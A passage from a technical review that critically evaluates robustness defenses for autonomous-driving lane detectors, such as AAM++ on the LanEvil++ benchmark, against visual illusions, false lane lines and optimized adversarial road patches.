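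The rectangles can cause the labeling problem described for Copyout. A seam that crosses the road diagonally needs a large rectangle, which may include part of a real line. Neither paper mentions adding labels for these parts.

The printed rule also seems wrong for low-attention areas. A low-attention area that hardly overlaps with the true lanes is background that the detector correctly ignored. The detector's mistakes would be low-attention areas that contain a lane line. If the software follows the printed rule, AAM++ pastes harmless background over places the detector relies on, which resembles cutout. This doesn't train the detector on its mistakes, though it could still help it learn to handle hidden lines.

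### The comparison on LanEvil++

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested AAM++ on LaneATT and UltraFast (also called UFLD) against the original AAM, PGD adversarial training, cutout, copy-paste, color changes and MixUp. Under the benchmark's illusions, AAM++ raised accuracy by 4.23 points on average. The original AAM had raised it by 3.76 points in the 2024 study. The paper reports that the other methods each raised accuracy by less than 1.5 points, with an average of 1.24.

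For PGD training, this conflicts with the 2024 study, which reported the same average gain of 1.24 points but a loss of 1.45 points for PGD. If that average had included PGD, the other four methods would have gained 1.91 points on average, which doesn't fit the statement that their gains were typically below 1.5. The average therefore probably covers only those four, and adding PGD would lower it to 0.70. The 2026 paper doesn't mention the loss or report a new figure for PGD, so the 2024 figure is the better guide.

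Zhang and colleagues chart the results for individual illusions but give only averages in the text, so a developer who cares mainly about shadows can't get the exact gain from the text. They also don't break the gains down by severity in the text, although severity mattered far more than the type of illusion.

Neither paper reports the defended detectors' accuracy on undisturbed images, which is the biggest gap. Illusions had lowered the accuracy of LaneATT and UltraFast by an average of 4.88 points, so a gain of 4.23 points on images with illusions would recover 87% of the loss if accuracy on undisturbed images stayed the same. If that accuracy also rose by 4.23 points, the detectors would be better overall, but illusions would lower their accuracy by as much as before. If it fell, the detectors would have become more accurate under illusions but less accurate in ordinary driving.

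Results for vision-language models suggest that the defense's gains come partly from general improvement. Zhang and colleagues extended their defense to these models by adding an optimized text prefix to each question, which raised the average grade under illusions by 3.82 points. Illusions had lowered the two tested models' grades by an average of 1.89 points. The defended models therefore scored higher on average with illusions than the undefended models did without them, which resistance to illusions alone can't explain.

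The researchers also tested snow, blur, noise and compression. LaneATT with the new defense beat the other methods by 1 to 2 points on several of these disturbances. They see this as a sign that the defense does more than fit the benchmark's illusions. That interpretation seems right, but a generally better detector would produce the same result.

In a further test that varied the method's settings one at a time, LaneATT's accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 89.8%. In the main results, undefended LaneATT reached only 78.9% on undisturbed images and 73.5% on disturbed ones. A gain of about four points is too small to explain the difference, so the test must have used different images or a different version of the detector. The test still gives a rough idea of random variation, because the final settings appear in all three series, with accuracies of 89.73%, 89.62% and 89.78%. If nothing else differed,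 repeated runs vary by at least 0.16 points. AAM++ beats the original AAM by only 0.47 points, so its extra step probably adds little.

Copyout would make a good control for the attention maps, because it also pastes pieces of training images into each other but picks them at random. If Copyout gained almost as much with the same number and size of pieces, the attention maps would be unnecessary. The copy-paste method in the comparison may not serve as this control, because its original version pastes whole objects rather than pieces of road.

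The choice of detector may matter more to a carmaker than the defense. If LaneATT gained the average 4.23 points, it would reach about 77.8% under illusions, below the 80.6% of undefended GANet. Zhang and colleagues report no closed-loop drives with AAM++, so its effect on steering is unknown.

### How much is familiarity with the simulator?

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues took LaneATT models, each trained on one of three real datasets, and trained them further on LanEvil++. The table shows F1 before and after this further training. LLAMAS is a dataset of over 100,000 highway images with labels from detailed maps.

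| Original training | Real test set, before | Real test set, after | Change | LanEvil++, before | LanEvil++, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.77 | 95.40 | −1.37 | 48.34 | 62.92 | +14.58 |
| CULane | 76.68 | 76.14 | −0.54 | 55.98 | 68.41 | +12.43 |
| LLAMAS | 93.74 | 93.09 | −0.65 | 58.26 | 66.95 | +8.69 |

Much of this large gain probably comes from familiarity with the simulator rather than greater robustness to the benchmark's illusions. The 40,000 training images contain none of those illusions, but they gave the models their first exposure to the simulator's roads, lighting and cameras. About 28% of the test images are also undisturbed, and the published scores don't separate them from the rest.

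In a smaller experiment in the opposite direction, models trained only on LanEvil++ images gained 2.67 points on TuSimple, 4.66 on CULane and 3.43 on LLAMAS after further training on 100 real images from each dataset, so even a little familiarity with a dataset can help. Comparing the gains on disturbed and undisturbed LanEvil++ images would show how much robustness the models had acquired. If scores on both rose by about 12 points, the further training would have had no specific effect against illusions.

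The TuSimple model's drop in performance on real roads is also larger than it first appears. Its shortfall from a perfect F1 grew by 42%, from 3.23 to 4.60 points, compared with 10% for the LLAMAS model and 2% for the CULane model. Mixing real images into the further training might prevent some of this loss, but the experiment didn't test this.

### From natural patterns to optimized patches

No published study appears to have trained a lane detector with cutout, MixUp, AAM, random patches or false markings and then optimized a road patch against it. Both LanEvil papers exclude adversarial attacks. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* does not establish whether training with its stripes of sunlight would help. The closest test is of the verifier by Xu and colleagues, which was trained on artificially drawn false lines, but it checks a detector's output without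 changing the detector.

Indirect evidence gives little reason to expect data augmentation or training on hard examples to protect much against optimized patches. In Sato and Chen's 2022 study, extra training on ordinary highway images improved driving with LaneATT and PolyLaneNet when there was no attack, but neither model became noticeably more resistant to DRP patches.

MixUp has some support in theory. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) proves that minimizing the MixUp loss also minimizes an upper bound on an approximation of the loss under attack. The approximation holds for small changes, and the predicted protection is mainly against attacks that take a single gradient step. The paper leaves stronger multi-step attacks to future work, so its analysis does not cover DRP patches, which are optimized over many steps.

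Two studies of patches in other tasks also suggest that such training has limits. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), which trains models to detect adversarial patches, adding random noise during training did not improve robustness to new patches. According to *IPG* (2025), even training on adversarial patches may protect a model only against similar patches, because the training patches tend to share certain positions and shapes. Augmentation with a few kinds of random patch could have the same weakness.

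Training on images with hidden areas has worked as part of a larger defense. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) covers different parts of a sign with masks, at least one of which is guaranteed to hide the whole patch, and compares the classifier's predictions. The defense fails on traffic signs unless the classifier was trained on masked images. But the masks remove the patch, and the training only helps the classifier recognize the sign from what is still visible. A mask large enough to hide a 36-meter road patch would also hide most of the lane.

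Augmentation is more likely to work against false lines than against DRP patches, because false lines have far fewer possible patterns. Stripes in the shadow study vary only in length, width, sideways position and angle. Ten values for each would give 10,000 stripes, so a training set of 40,000 images could include every stripe four times. A DRP patch with only 100 spots, each either stained or clean, has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible patterns, so random stains would almost never come close to the arrangement an optimizer finds.

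Protection against false lines would be valuable in itself. Sato and Chen (2021) consider drawn lines less effective than DRP patches but a more serious vulnerability because they are so easy to put on a road. A developer could paste unlabeled stripes into training images in correct perspective, then test the detector on all 10,000. This would come close to a complete adaptive test for single stripes, though not for the pairs that misled OpenPilot.
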